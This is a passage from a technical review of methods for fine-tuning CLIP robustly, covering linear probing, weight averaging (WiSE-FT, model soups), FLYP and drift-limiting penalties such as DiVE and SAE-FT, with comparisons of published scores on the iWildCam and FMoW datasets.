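where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $W_0$ is the starting head, and $K(x, x_i)$ describes how strongly training on example $i$ affects the features of $x$. The vector $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. A probed head makes smaller errors, so $\delta_i$ is smaller and the features move less.

Doubling the head's weights $W_0$ doubles the change in the features for a given $\delta_i$ but quadruples the resulting change in the class scores, so the network can reach the same scores with half as much movement in its features. Probing with the cross-entropy loss tends to enlarge the head considerably. This makes the model's predicted probabilities less reliable, but dividing the class scores by a suitable constant can correct them. Tomihari and Sato tested this on language tasks, not images.

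*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analyses a simpler kind of linear network and finds that the relative size of the layers' weights also matters. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers lets the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features. This helps most when the new task needs only some of those features. This suggests that a head's accuracy isn't the only property worth controlling before fine-tuning.

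### What LP-FT preserves in CLIP

Although LP-FT does little to improve OOD scores on WILDS, it can preserve much of CLIP's general ability. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on one WILDS dataset and then tested its zero-shot accuracy on ten unrelated datasets, including ones of food, cars and pets.

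| Method | Average on ten other datasets, after iWildCam | Average on ten other datasets, after FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2 | 44.6 |
| LP-FT | 51.6 | 57.9 |

After training on FMoW, LP-FT kept 13 points more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning, but its lead on FMoW's OOD images was only about a point. Most of the abilities it preserved were apparently of little use for recognising buildings from above, though they are a reason to prefer LP-FT if the model also has to do other work. After training on iWildCam, LP-FT kept only 1.4 points more zero-shot accuracy, so starting from a probed head doesn't reliably protect CLIP's other abilities.

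## Averaging the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned models

LP-FT is designed to protect pretrained features during fine-tuning. Another approach is to fine-tune as usual and then move the weights part of the way back to their zero-shot values. *WiSE-FT* (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), introduced by Wortsman and colleagues, does this by averaging each parameter of the fine-tuned model with the same parameter of the zero-shot model.

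The procedure starts from CLIP's image encoder and its text-derived head. Call all their parameters together $\theta_0$. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task's labels turns these into $\theta_1$. One then picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and classifies images with

$$
\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .
$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model and $\alpha=1$ the fine-tuned one. Averaging produces a single model that is the same size as the fine-tuned one and takes no more compute to run. Trying another $\alpha$ requires a new evaluation but no new training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when there is no particular reason to choose another value.

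### From averaged outputs to averaged weights

If fine-tuning changes only the head, the encoder's features $g(x)$ are the same in both models, and

$$
\big((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big)^{\top} g(x) = (1-\alpha)\,W_0^{\top}g(x) + \alpha\,W_1^{\top}g(x).
$$

Averaging the weights is then the same as running both models and averaging their class scores, an old and reliable way of combining classifiers.

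In a network with more than one layer, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging outputs, and it can fail completely. Take the tiny network $f(x) = vBx$. The weights $v=1, B=1$ and the weights $v=-1, B=-1$ both compute $f(x)=x$, but their average is $v=B=0$, which always outputs zero. Real networks also have many different weight settings that compute the same function. If two networks are trained from different random weights, averaging their weights usually gives a network that does no better than chance.

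Two models that share a starting point are much more likely to be compatible. Suppose the pretrained weights are $v=1, B=1$ and fine-tuning changes them to $v=1.2, B=0.9$. The two models multiply the input by 1 and 1.08, and the model with averaged weights multiplies it by $1.1 \times 0.95 = 1.045$, very close to the average of 1.04. In general, if the network's output changes linearly with its parameters along the straight path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, then

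$$
f(\theta_\alpha) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta_1-\theta_0) = (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0) + \alpha f(\theta_1),
$$

and averaging weights again equals averaging outputs. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps from a good starting point, so this can be a reasonable approximation.

Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the error stays low along the straight path between their weights. The usual definition assumes that the two models are about equally accurate, which a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version often are not. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compared the averaged model with a baseline that randomly picks a model for each image, using the fine-tuned model with probability $\alpha$ and the zero-shot model otherwise. This baseline has an expected accuracy of $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_1)$. On ImageNet and five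 shifted versions of it, the averaged model did at least this well at every $\alpha$. On each test set, it also matched or beat both original models at some value of $\alpha$.

### Results on ImageNet and WILDS

For CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered average accuracy on the five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights at $\alpha=0.5$ raised shifted accuracy to 76.9% and ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%. When Wortsman and colleagues trained and averaged only the head, accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 72.6% to 75.9%, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

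The same model also improved on both WILDS datasets:

| | Fine-tuned | Averaged, $\alpha=0.5$ | Averaged, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| FMoW, OOD worst-region accuracy | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |

The last column uses the $\alpha$ that gave the best result, which a user wouldn't know in advance. Using this $\alpha$ adds little to the OOD scores, so the gains don't depend on finding the best value.

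On FMoW, averaging raised the OOD score by 3.5 points and lowered the ID score slightly, so the gain is in robustness rather than general accuracy. On iWildCam, averaging raised the OOD score by 6.2 points and the ID score by 3.7, so the OOD gain partly reflects better classification of camera-trap photographs in general. The gap between scores on old and new cameras still shrank, from 12.2 points to 9.7.

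### Why averaging with a weak model can help

On ImageNet's shifted versions, the zero-shot model is more accurate than the fine-tuned one, so its contribution to the average is clear. On WILDS, the zero-shot model is weak, with OOD scores of only 15.5 on iWildCam and 23.8% on FMoW. Researchers have offered several explanations for why including it might still help.

One explanation is that the two models make different mistakes and each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a photograph of a deer a score of 5.2 for "cattle" and 5.0 for "deer", while the zero-shot model gives 4.0 and 6.0. The averages are 4.6 and 5.5, so the combined answer is "deer", which is correct. If the fine-tuned model had been more confident and given "cattle" 8.0, the average for "cattle" would have been 6.0 and the combined answer would have been wrong. A weak model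 can therefore help when the other model's top scores are close, without overturning its clear answers, provided that the weak model is seldom confidently wrong.

Wortsman and colleagues measured the margin between each model's highest and second-highest class scores. The fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ordinary ImageNet images, and the zero-shot model generally had the larger margin on shifted ones. When the two models predicted different classes for a shifted image, the combined model's prediction usually matched the zero-shot model's, except on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

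Averaging the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and an independently trained EfficientNet-B6 also helped. It raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 62.3% to 75.9% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. The two models share no starting point, so the gain must come from their answers complementing each other. But none of these checks used WILDS, where zero-shot CLIP gets far fewer answers right and so has less to add to the average.

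A second explanation is that averaging the weights brings the image features back toward those of the zero-shot model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* compares models with a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of features have the same geometry. Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet left its features with a similarity of only 0.40 to the zero-shot features. Averaging the two models' weights raised this to 0.83, while averaging their feature vectors raised it only to 0.67.

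Averaging may help on iWildCam, where linear probing showed that CLIP's features are much better than one would expect from its zero-shot score. The averaged model could recover some of these features while still using what its head learned from the labels.

The third explanation is geometric. If low-error parameters form a basin, fine-tuning may end near its edge, and averaging may bring the model closer to the centre. In that case, the zero-shot model doesn't need to be accurate itself, as long as averaging with it moves the fine-tuned model towards the centre. On ImageNet, training less, whether through lower learning rates, fewer epochs or early stopping, gave worse combinations of ID and OOD accuracy than averaging did. Only other forms of averaging matched it, such as a running average of the parameters during training, starting from the zero-shot model.

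Weight averaging has had a loosely similar benefit in language models. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged early and late checkpoints of models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The early checkpoints were less accurate on a single attempt but more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, because their answers varied more. The averaged models did well on both measures. A checkpoint can therefore be useful in an average even if its single-attempt accuracy is lower, though this experiment didn't test distribution shifts such as new cameras or years.

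Averaging the outputs of the two ViT-L/14@336px models on iWildCam would help separate these explanations. If that gave the same 6-point gain, complementary answers would be enough to explain it. A much smaller gain would point to the features or the shape of the basin.

### Weaker results with ViT-B/16

Goyal and colleagues tested averaging with the smaller ViT-B/16 and found no benefit for plain fine-tuning on either WILDS dataset. They tried ten values of $\alpha$ and kept the one with the best score on ID validation images. On iWildCam, the scores were 48.1 ID and 35.0 OOD both with and without averaging. On FMoW, they saw no gain for plain fine-tuning or any of the other standard methods. The same procedure raised average OOD accuracy on ImageNet from 54.8% to 61.3%, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the WILDS results.

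The identical iWildCam scores suggest that $\alpha=1$, which means no averaging, performed best on the ID validation images. They don't show that every average would do worse at new cameras. Averaging helped a little when fine-tuning started from a probed head, raising LP-FT's OOD score on iWildCam from 34.7 to 35.7.

The 2026 paper on sparse autoencoders also used ViT-B/16:

| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD worst region |
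|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned (scores from an earlier paper) | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| Averaged, $\alpha=0.5$ | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| Averaged, best $\alpha$ | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |

The best $\alpha$ was 0.8 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW. The first row comes from a different training run in another paper, so its differences from the averaged models may not be due to averaging. The averaged models score lower on iWildCam, even at the best $\alpha$, and about 2 points higher on FMoW. Plain fine-tuning is the case $\alpha=1$, so the best average can't be worse than its own fine-tuned model on the score used to choose $\alpha$. The fine-tuned model behind the iWildCam averages was therefore probably weaker than the one in the first row.

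The comparison between different values of $\alpha$ is more reliable. On iWildCam, using $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of the best $\alpha$ lowered ViT-B/16's performance by 6.2 points ID and 2.3 points OOD, so the default of 0.5 is a poor choice for this model on this dataset. For ViT-L/14@336px, the same change lowered OOD performance by only 0.3 points and did not lower ID performance.

### Model size, learning rate and the choice of α

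A larger model does not always benefit more from averaging. On ImageNet's shifted versions, $\alpha=0.5$ added 9.2 points for ViT-B/16 and 8.3 for ViT-L/14@336px. Size may matter on WILDS because the smaller model has lower zero-shot scores on both datasets. It also has to change more of what it computes to do the task well, so moving halfway back to the zero-shot weights may undo too much of that change.

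The learning rate affects how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights and how much robustness averaging can recover. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs at rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by up to 8 points. Averaging helps most after aggressive fine-tuning, because a model that stayed robust under a lower rate has less to gain. Wortsman and colleagues used the higher rate by default, while the 2026 comparison used $10^{-5}$ and Goyal and colleagues chose among five rates by ID validation score.

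How $\alpha$ is chosen also matters, because ID and OOD accuracy peak at different values. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, ID accuracy is highest at about $\alpha=0.7$, but average accuracy on the shifted sets is highest at 0.4. Choosing $\alpha$ by ID validation therefore puts too much weight on the fine-tuned model for the shifted sets. Accuracy on them is 60.6% at 0.7, which is below the 63.5% at 0.4 but well above the fine-tuned model's 53.8%.

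This can't explain the whole disagreement on iWildCam. For ViT-L/14@336px, $\alpha=0.5$ also matched the best ID score, so choosing by ID performance would probably have led to averaging, but for ViT-B/16 it did not. Something else about the models or their training must also differ, but no study has varied model size and learning rate separately on WILDS to find out which matters.

One could choose $\alpha$ using the OOD validation images in WILDS, and an ecologist could do the same with labelled photographs from a few new cameras. Testing a range of values on these images would take little compute. Smaller values tend to work better when labelled training images are very scarce. Wortsman and colleagues found that, with one training image per class on seven ordinary image datasets, averages close to the zero-shot model did best, and the best $\alpha$ rose as they added images.

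### Model soups

Averaging can also combine several fine-tuned models, without the zero-shot model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers usually fine-tune many versions of a model with different settings and keep only the best one. Its *uniform soup* instead averages the weights of all the versions. Its *greedy soup* goes through them from best to worst on held-out images and adds each one to the average only if that doesn't lower accuracy on those images.

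They fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, and the greedy soup kept five of them:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Averaging the outputs of all models | 81.2 | 50.8 |

Both soups beat the best single model by about 3 points or more under shift. Averaging the models' outputs did about as well as the greedy soup but required running all 72 models on every image. However, averaging outputs makes predicted probabilities more reliable, unlike averaging weights.

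Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when a soup of two models should beat the average of their outputs. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the cross-entropy loss of each combination:

$$
\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha - \mathcal{L}^{\text{outputs}}_\alpha \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).
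$$

The first term favours the soup if the loss curves upward along the path, like a bowl. In the second, $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' scores for class $Y$. The variance is taken over the classes, weighted by the soup's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ is a constant that rescales the scores. This term can only favour averaging outputs, but it is small when the two models make similar predictions or the soup gives one class most of the probability. The approximation predicted the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate.

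On iWildCam, a soup of more than 70 ViT-L models scored 57.6 ID and 43.3 OOD, while a single fine-tuned ViT-L scored 55.8 and 41.4, according to the leaderboard results that Goyal and colleagues list. The OOD gain of about 2 points is modest for so much training, and its size is uncertain because the margins of error are 1.0 point for the soup and 0.5 for the single model. WiSE-FT scored higher, at 46.1 OOD, and needs only one fine-tuning run, but it used higher-resolution images. Soups are still useful when the zero-shot model is too weak to be worth averaging in, because every model in a soup has been fine-tuned on the task.

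### When averaging fails

High learning rates are the best-documented cause of failure. In the soup experiments, high learning rates could push models so far apart that error rose sharply between them. The greedy procedure usually rejected such models because they were also less accurate, but a uniform soup includes them. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) also reports failures when learning rate or weight decay is too large. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can end up in different basins if their learning rates or regularisation strengths differ greatly. It calls the exact conditions for success an open theoretical problem.

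Starting from the same pretrained model doesn't guarantee that two fine-tuned models are safe to average, either. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models usually stay in one basin, but that random variation in training can send fine-tuned language models into different basins. It adds that models with similar features may still not be safe to average, because different arrangements of weights can produce the same features, as in the tiny network above.

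Averaging also helps little when the models are too similar, because the average of two runs that end at nearly the same parameters is nearly the same model. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging helped pairs of models more when fine-tuning had moved them in more different directions from the starting point. Varying the learning rate, the random seed or the image distortions in training could produce such pairs. *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026), however, reports that averaging gains little when the models differ only in learning rate. A path without a rise in error is therefore necessary for averaging to work, but it doesn't ensure an improvement.

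Checking only the loss along the path can also mislead. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some averaged models had a lower loss than both originals even though accuracy dropped along the path. For iWildCam, it would help to check macro F1 as well, since an averaged model could have a lower loss on common animals but be worse at recognizing rare ones.

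## Contrastive fine-tuning and later methods that limit drift

Weight averaging repairs a model after fine-tuning. Other methods change the fine-tuning loss so that the model learns the task while keeping more of what it learned in pretraining. One such method reuses the pretraining loss. Most later methods add a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model and differ mainly in what they try to hold fixed.

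### FLYP

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP uses the text encoder at most to initialize the classification head. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (FLYP), by Goyal and colleagues, keeps both encoders and the contrastive loss. Each training step takes a batch of labelled images (256 for iWildCam and FMoW), turns each label into a caption with a template such as "a photo of a {label}", and updates both encoders using the same loss as CLIP's pretraining. The fine-tuned model classifies images the same way a zero-shot model does.

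With ViT-B/16, FLYP scored 52.2 ID and 35.6 OOD on iWildCam, and 68.6% ID and 41.3% OOD on FMoW. On iWildCam, it beat full fine-tuning by 4.1 points at familiar cameras but only 0.6 at new ones. On FMoW, it beat full fine-tuning by 2.1 points OOD but only 0.1 ID.

With weight averaging, the larger ViT-L/14@336px reached 59.9 ID and 46.0 OOD on iWildCam. Goyal and colleagues presented this as the highest reported result, 2.7 OOD points above the top of the leaderboard. The ID score was the highest reported, but WiSE-FT had already reached 46.1 OOD with the same model.

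Later papers found a smaller advantage for FLYP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports figures from the developers of a rival method, in which FLYP with ViT-B/16 beats full fine-tuning on iWildCam by 1.3 points ID and 1.0 OOD but trails it by 0.1 on FMoW's worst region. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) lists ID scores on iWildCam of 50.3 for full fine-tuning and 50.1 for FLYP. Some of FLYP's original lead may therefore reflect how carefully each paper tuned the two methods.

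### Why FLYP works

FLYP differs from full fine-tuning in several ways at once, so Goyal and colleagues changed them one at a time. On iWildCam:

| Change to FLYP | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss, both encoders still trained | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Cross-entropy added to the contrastive loss with equal weight | −2.6 | −0.5 |

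Both the loss and the trainable text encoder seem to matter at familiar cameras. At new cameras, the differences are at most slightly larger than the uncertainty in FLYP's score, so the ablations provide little evidence there. FLYP's gains don't come from varied caption wording, since one template worked as well as 80 on ImageNet.

The most puzzling ablation concerns *class collisions*, which occur when a batch contains several images of the same class, as it usually does. The contrastive loss treats only one caption as correct for each image, so it trains the model to match a photograph of a deer with its own "deer" caption and not with the identical caption of another deer. When Goyal and colleagues masked the colliding terms on PatchCamelyon, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, even though these terms look like a flaw in the loss. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning should match pretraining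 exactly.

Some algebra suggests another reading. Suppose that a batch contains $n_k$ images of class $k$, all with the same caption and so the same text vector $w_k$. For an image with vector $u$ and class $c$, the image-to-caption part of the loss is

$$
-\log\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot w_c}}{\sum_k n_k\, e^{s\,u\cdot w_k}}
= -\log\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot w_c+\log n_c}}{\sum_k e^{s\,u\cdot w_k+\log n_k}} + \log n_c .
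$$

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The rest is ordinary cross-entropy, except that $\log n_k$ is added to each class's logit, which favors classes that are common in the batch. Collisions between identical captions are therefore harmless in this half of the loss.

PatchCamelyon has two classes of about equal size, so a batch of 256 holds roughly 128 captions of each. If masking removes an image's other 127 or so correct captions from the sum, the image is compared with one correct caption and about 128 wrong ones. This changes the balance between the classes considerably, which alone could explain the drop in accuracy.

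The frequency bonus might also explain some of FLYP's gain on iWildCam. In a training batch with 85 empty frames and one deer, "empty" gets a bonus of 4.4 and "deer" gets none. The bonus is absent at test time, so the model should predict rare species more readily than one trained with plain cross-entropy, which would help macro F1. Nobody has tested this, and the bonus can't explain the gains on ImageNet, where the classes are about equally common. Goyal and colleagues found no single ingredient that accounts for FLYP's results and left the cause as an open problem.

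Oh and colleagues do treat all images of a class as correct matches. They report that on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, this change raised ID accuracy from 73.7% to 78.4% and OOD accuracy from 46.4% to 51.0%. This doesn't contradict the PatchCamelyon result, because the captions Oh and colleagues use also name the distortion applied to each training image. Two captions of the same class therefore usually differ, and treating one of them as wrong hurts accuracy.

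### Penalties on weights and text-side context

Most of FLYP's successors minimise a sum of two terms,

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda R ,
$$

where $R$ measures how far the model has moved from its pretrained state and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

**L2-SP** is the oldest of these penalties. It penalizes the squared distance between the current and pretrained parameters, $R = \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, it beat full fine-tuning by 3.1 points on ImageNet's shifted versions but by at most half a point on iWildCam and FMoW. Parameter distance is a crude measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because some parameters affect the outputs far more than others. The effect of L2-SP also varies between models. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025), it raised OOD macro F1 on iWildCam from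 22.3 to 26.1 with ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 45.4 to 35.2 with ViT-L/14.

**CAR-FT** penalizes changes in how the model classifies an image's context. It compares each image with text prompts that describe contexts, such as a photo or a sketch, and turns the similarities into probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the pretrained model's probabilities to the current ones. Because the penalty covers only context, fine-tuning can still change the model's predictions about which animal an image shows.

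**StarFT** builds on FLYP and targets misleading cues, which are features that shouldn't decide the class. A language model writes descriptions of these features, and StarFT inserts them into the text prompts. It then keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions for those prompts close to the zero-shot model's. In principle, this suits camera traps, since a fixed camera's background is a misleading cue.

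With ViT-B/16, CAR-FT scored 37.0 OOD on iWildCam and StarFT 37.1, compared with 35.6 for full fine-tuning in the same set of results. On FMoW, both gained less than a point over full fine-tuning. ImageNet results can be poor predictors of WILDS results. CaRot, a related method that trains the model to match a running average of itself, beat full fine-tuning by 4.6 points on ImageNet's shifted versions but scored only 29.2 OOD on iWildCam and 26.8% on FMoW, far below full fine-tuning on both.

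### Preserving the relations between vectors

*DiVE*, from Suzuki and colleagues, allows image and text vectors to move as long as they all shift by the same amount in the same direction, which preserves the distances between them. Keeping the vectors fixed would prevent drift, but it would also prevent the model from learning the task.

The method needs a reference set of ordinary images with captions, and Suzuki and colleagues used CC3M, which has about three million pairs from the web. For reference pair $j$, let $p_j$ be the change in the image's vector since pretraining and $q_j$ the change in the caption's vector. DiVE adds two penalties to FLYP's loss, averaged over a batch of $B$ reference pairs:

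$$
R = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big(\lVert p_j-m\rVert^2+\lVert q_j-m\rVert^2\Big) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\lVert p_j-q_j\rVert^2 .
$$

Here $m$ is a running average of all the changes. The first penalty pulls every change towards this average, and the second keeps each image's change close to its caption's change.

Suzuki and colleagues checked whether this preserves the arrangement of the vectors by fine-tuning on ImageNet and correlating the distances between vectors before and after. The correlation was 0.825 for FLYP and 0.981 for DiVE. On iWildCam, DiVE scored 53.1 ID and 37.2 OOD, 0.9 and 1.6 points above FLYP's original scores. On FMoW, it scored 69.9% ID and 42.3% OOD, gains of 1.3 and 1.0 points. A stricter method that penalises any change in the reference images' vectors did about as well as DiVE on iWildCam's new cameras but reached only 67.0% ID on FMoW, below full fine-tuning.

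DiVE's clearest benefit is that it keeps almost all of the model's zero-shot accuracy outside the benchmark. After training on FMoW, its zero-shot accuracy on ten other datasets averaged 65.1%, compared with 66.0% before fine-tuning and 45.1% after FLYP. However, on ImageNet, DiVE took 64% longer per epoch than FLYP and used 2.7 times as much memory.

### Preserving the model's outputs

Yuan and colleagues argue that parameters and features are only stand-ins for what matters, which is the function the model computes. Since real OOD images aren't available during training, they distort each training image $x_i$ at random to get a substitute $\tilde{x}_i$, and use the penalty

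$$
R = \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)-f_0(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\big).
$$

The first term keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on distorted images close to those of the pretrained model $f_0$. The second trains the fine-tuned model to give similar outputs for an image and its distorted copy, which is a form of training on distorted images and has little to do with pretraining.

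With ViT-B/16, this method scored 51.7 ID and 39.3 OOD on iWildCam, the highest OOD score for this model in any of these papers. This is weak evidence for the method, because most of the apparent improvement comes from a weak baseline. Yuan and colleagues' full fine-tuning baseline scored only 22.3 OOD, 13 points below Goyal and colleagues' result with the same model. Yuan and colleagues also describe training and test splits that together contain more images than all of iWildCam in WILDS, so their scores may not be comparable with others. With ViT-L/14, where their baseline was strong, the penalty lowered the OOD score from 45.4 to 43.4.

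On FMoW they report average OOD accuracy, which rose from 61.2% to 62.2% with ViT-B/16. They give no worst-region accuracy.

### SAE-FT and interpretable features

*SAE-FT* (2026) limits which visual concepts fine-tuning may use. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, many of which people can recognise. For ViT-B/16, the autoencoder learns a dictionary of 2,048 features from the zero-shot model's image vectors and describes each image with the 16 that fit best. If $r$ is an image's vector, then

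$$
s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e r), \qquad r \approx W_d\, s ,
$$

where TopK keeps the 16 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions that correspond to the features. Training the autoencoder requires no labels, and it stays frozen during fine-tuning.

The dictionary also shows in more detail than the overall similarity scores how fine-tuning changes CLIP's features. Those scores were 0.40 after plain fine-tuning on ImageNet and 0.83 after weight averaging. Only 19% of an image's original features remain active after fine-tuning, and 43% after averaging. Using the mean of the fine-tuned vectors for every image would give a smaller error than the dictionary does.

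SAE-FT adds two penalties to ordinary cross-entropy training. Let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta s$ be the changes in an image's vector and in its feature activations since pretraining. The first penalty is

$$
R_{\text{resid}} = \lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 .
$$

It is zero if changes in the dictionary's features fully account for the change in the vector, and it grows as the vector moves in ways the dictionary can't describe. The second penalty is

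$$
R_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P} (1-m_k)\,\lvert s_k^{\text{ft}}\rvert ,
$$

where $P$ is the size of the dictionary, $s_k^{\text{ft}}$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the fine-tuned model, and $m_k$ is 1 if the feature was active for this image in the zero-shot model and 0 otherwise. Only newly active features add to the penalty. Because exactly 16 features are active at a time, discouraging new ones also discourages dropping old ones. The model can still change how strongly each feature counts.

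In one ImageNet example, the zero-shot model labels a pirate ship as a schooner. Both the "schooner" and "pirate ship" features are active, but "schooner" is stronger. SAE-FT reverses their order, which corrects the label without incurring the second penalty. The penalty would have applied if the model had instead recognised the ship by a previously inactive feature.

With ViT-B/16, SAE-FT scored 49.6 ID and 38.1 OOD on iWildCam, and 69.2% and 42.8% on FMoW. The same paper's simple feature penalty, which uses $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$ and no dictionary, matched SAE-FT exactly on FMoW, so interpretable features added nothing there. On iWildCam, its OOD score was 3.4 points lower than SAE-FT's. The paper attributes this gap to the zero-shot model being weak on camera traps and having to change more, which SAE-FT permits and the plain penalty doesn't. That is reasonable, but zero-shot CLIP is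 also weak on FMoW, where the two methods tied.

The method adds only about 5% to the computation on ImageNet, but it is sensitive to the dictionary's design. Doubling the number of active features from 16 to 32, without retuning the penalties, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.6% to 46.3%.

### AutoFT

The best thing to hold fixed may depend on the task, so *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) searches for the loss. This loss is a weighted sum of nine terms, including cross-entropy, FLYP's contrastive loss and the distance to the pretrained parameters, so L2-SP and FLYP are special cases. The search also covers the learning rate, weight decay and random seed.

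In each trial, AutoFT briefly fine-tunes the model with one set of loss weights and scores it on a labelled out-of-distribution validation set of up to 1,000 images. An optimiser uses the results so far to propose the next weights. After up to hundreds of trials, AutoFT does one full fine-tuning run with the best loss. The trials are so short that the search adds at most 5% to the computation on most benchmarks.

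Choi and colleagues report that AutoFT, using ViT-L/14@336px, improves on the previous best methods by 6.0% on iWildCam and 1.5% on FMoW. If these are percentage points and the earlier iWildCam record was FLYP's 46.0, AutoFT scores about 52 on iWildCam.

The comparison favors AutoFT because it was tuned on OOD validation images, while FLYP and DiVE were tuned on ID ones. Those OOD images show directly which losses work under a shift, even though they come from different sources than the test images. AutoFT can also use them to pick a lucky random seed. WILDS allows OOD validation, but the same images would help tune any other method's learning rate, stopping point or averaging weight. A fair test would give FLYP and WiSE-FT the same 1,000 images and measure how much of AutoFT's 6-point lead remains.

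### The published scores compared

The table shows macro F1 for iWildCam. For FMoW, it shows accuracy on ID images and worst-region accuracy on OOD images. The CAR-FT and StarFT scores come from the SAE-FT paper, and the AutoFT scores are estimates based on the reported improvements. A dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure.

| Method | Backbone and image width | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD | Settings chosen on |
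|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | ViT-B/16, 224 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 | ID validation |
| L2-SP | ViT-B/16, 224 | 48.6 | 35.3 | 68.6 | 39.4 | ID validation |
| FLYP | ViT-B/16, 224 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 | ID validation |
| FLYP, averaged | ViT-B/16, 224 | 52.5 | 37.1 | – | – | ID validation |
| CAR-FT | ViT-B/16, 224 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 68.4 | 40.7 | unspecified |
| StarFT | ViT-B/16, 224 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 | unspecified |
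| DiVE | ViT-B/16, 224 | 53.1 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 42.3 | ID validation; penalty strength on ImageNet |
| Output penalty (Yuan and colleagues) | ViT-B/16, 224 | 51.7 | 39.3 | – | – | unspecified |
| SAE-FT | ViT-B/16, 224 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 | a search, data unspecified |
| WiSE-FT | ViT-L/14, 336 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 49.5 | fixed $\alpha=0.5$ |
| FLYP, averaged | ViT-L/14, 336 | 59.9 | 46.0 | – | – | ID validation |
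| AutoFT | ViT-L/14, 336 | – | about 52 | – | about 51 | OOD validation |

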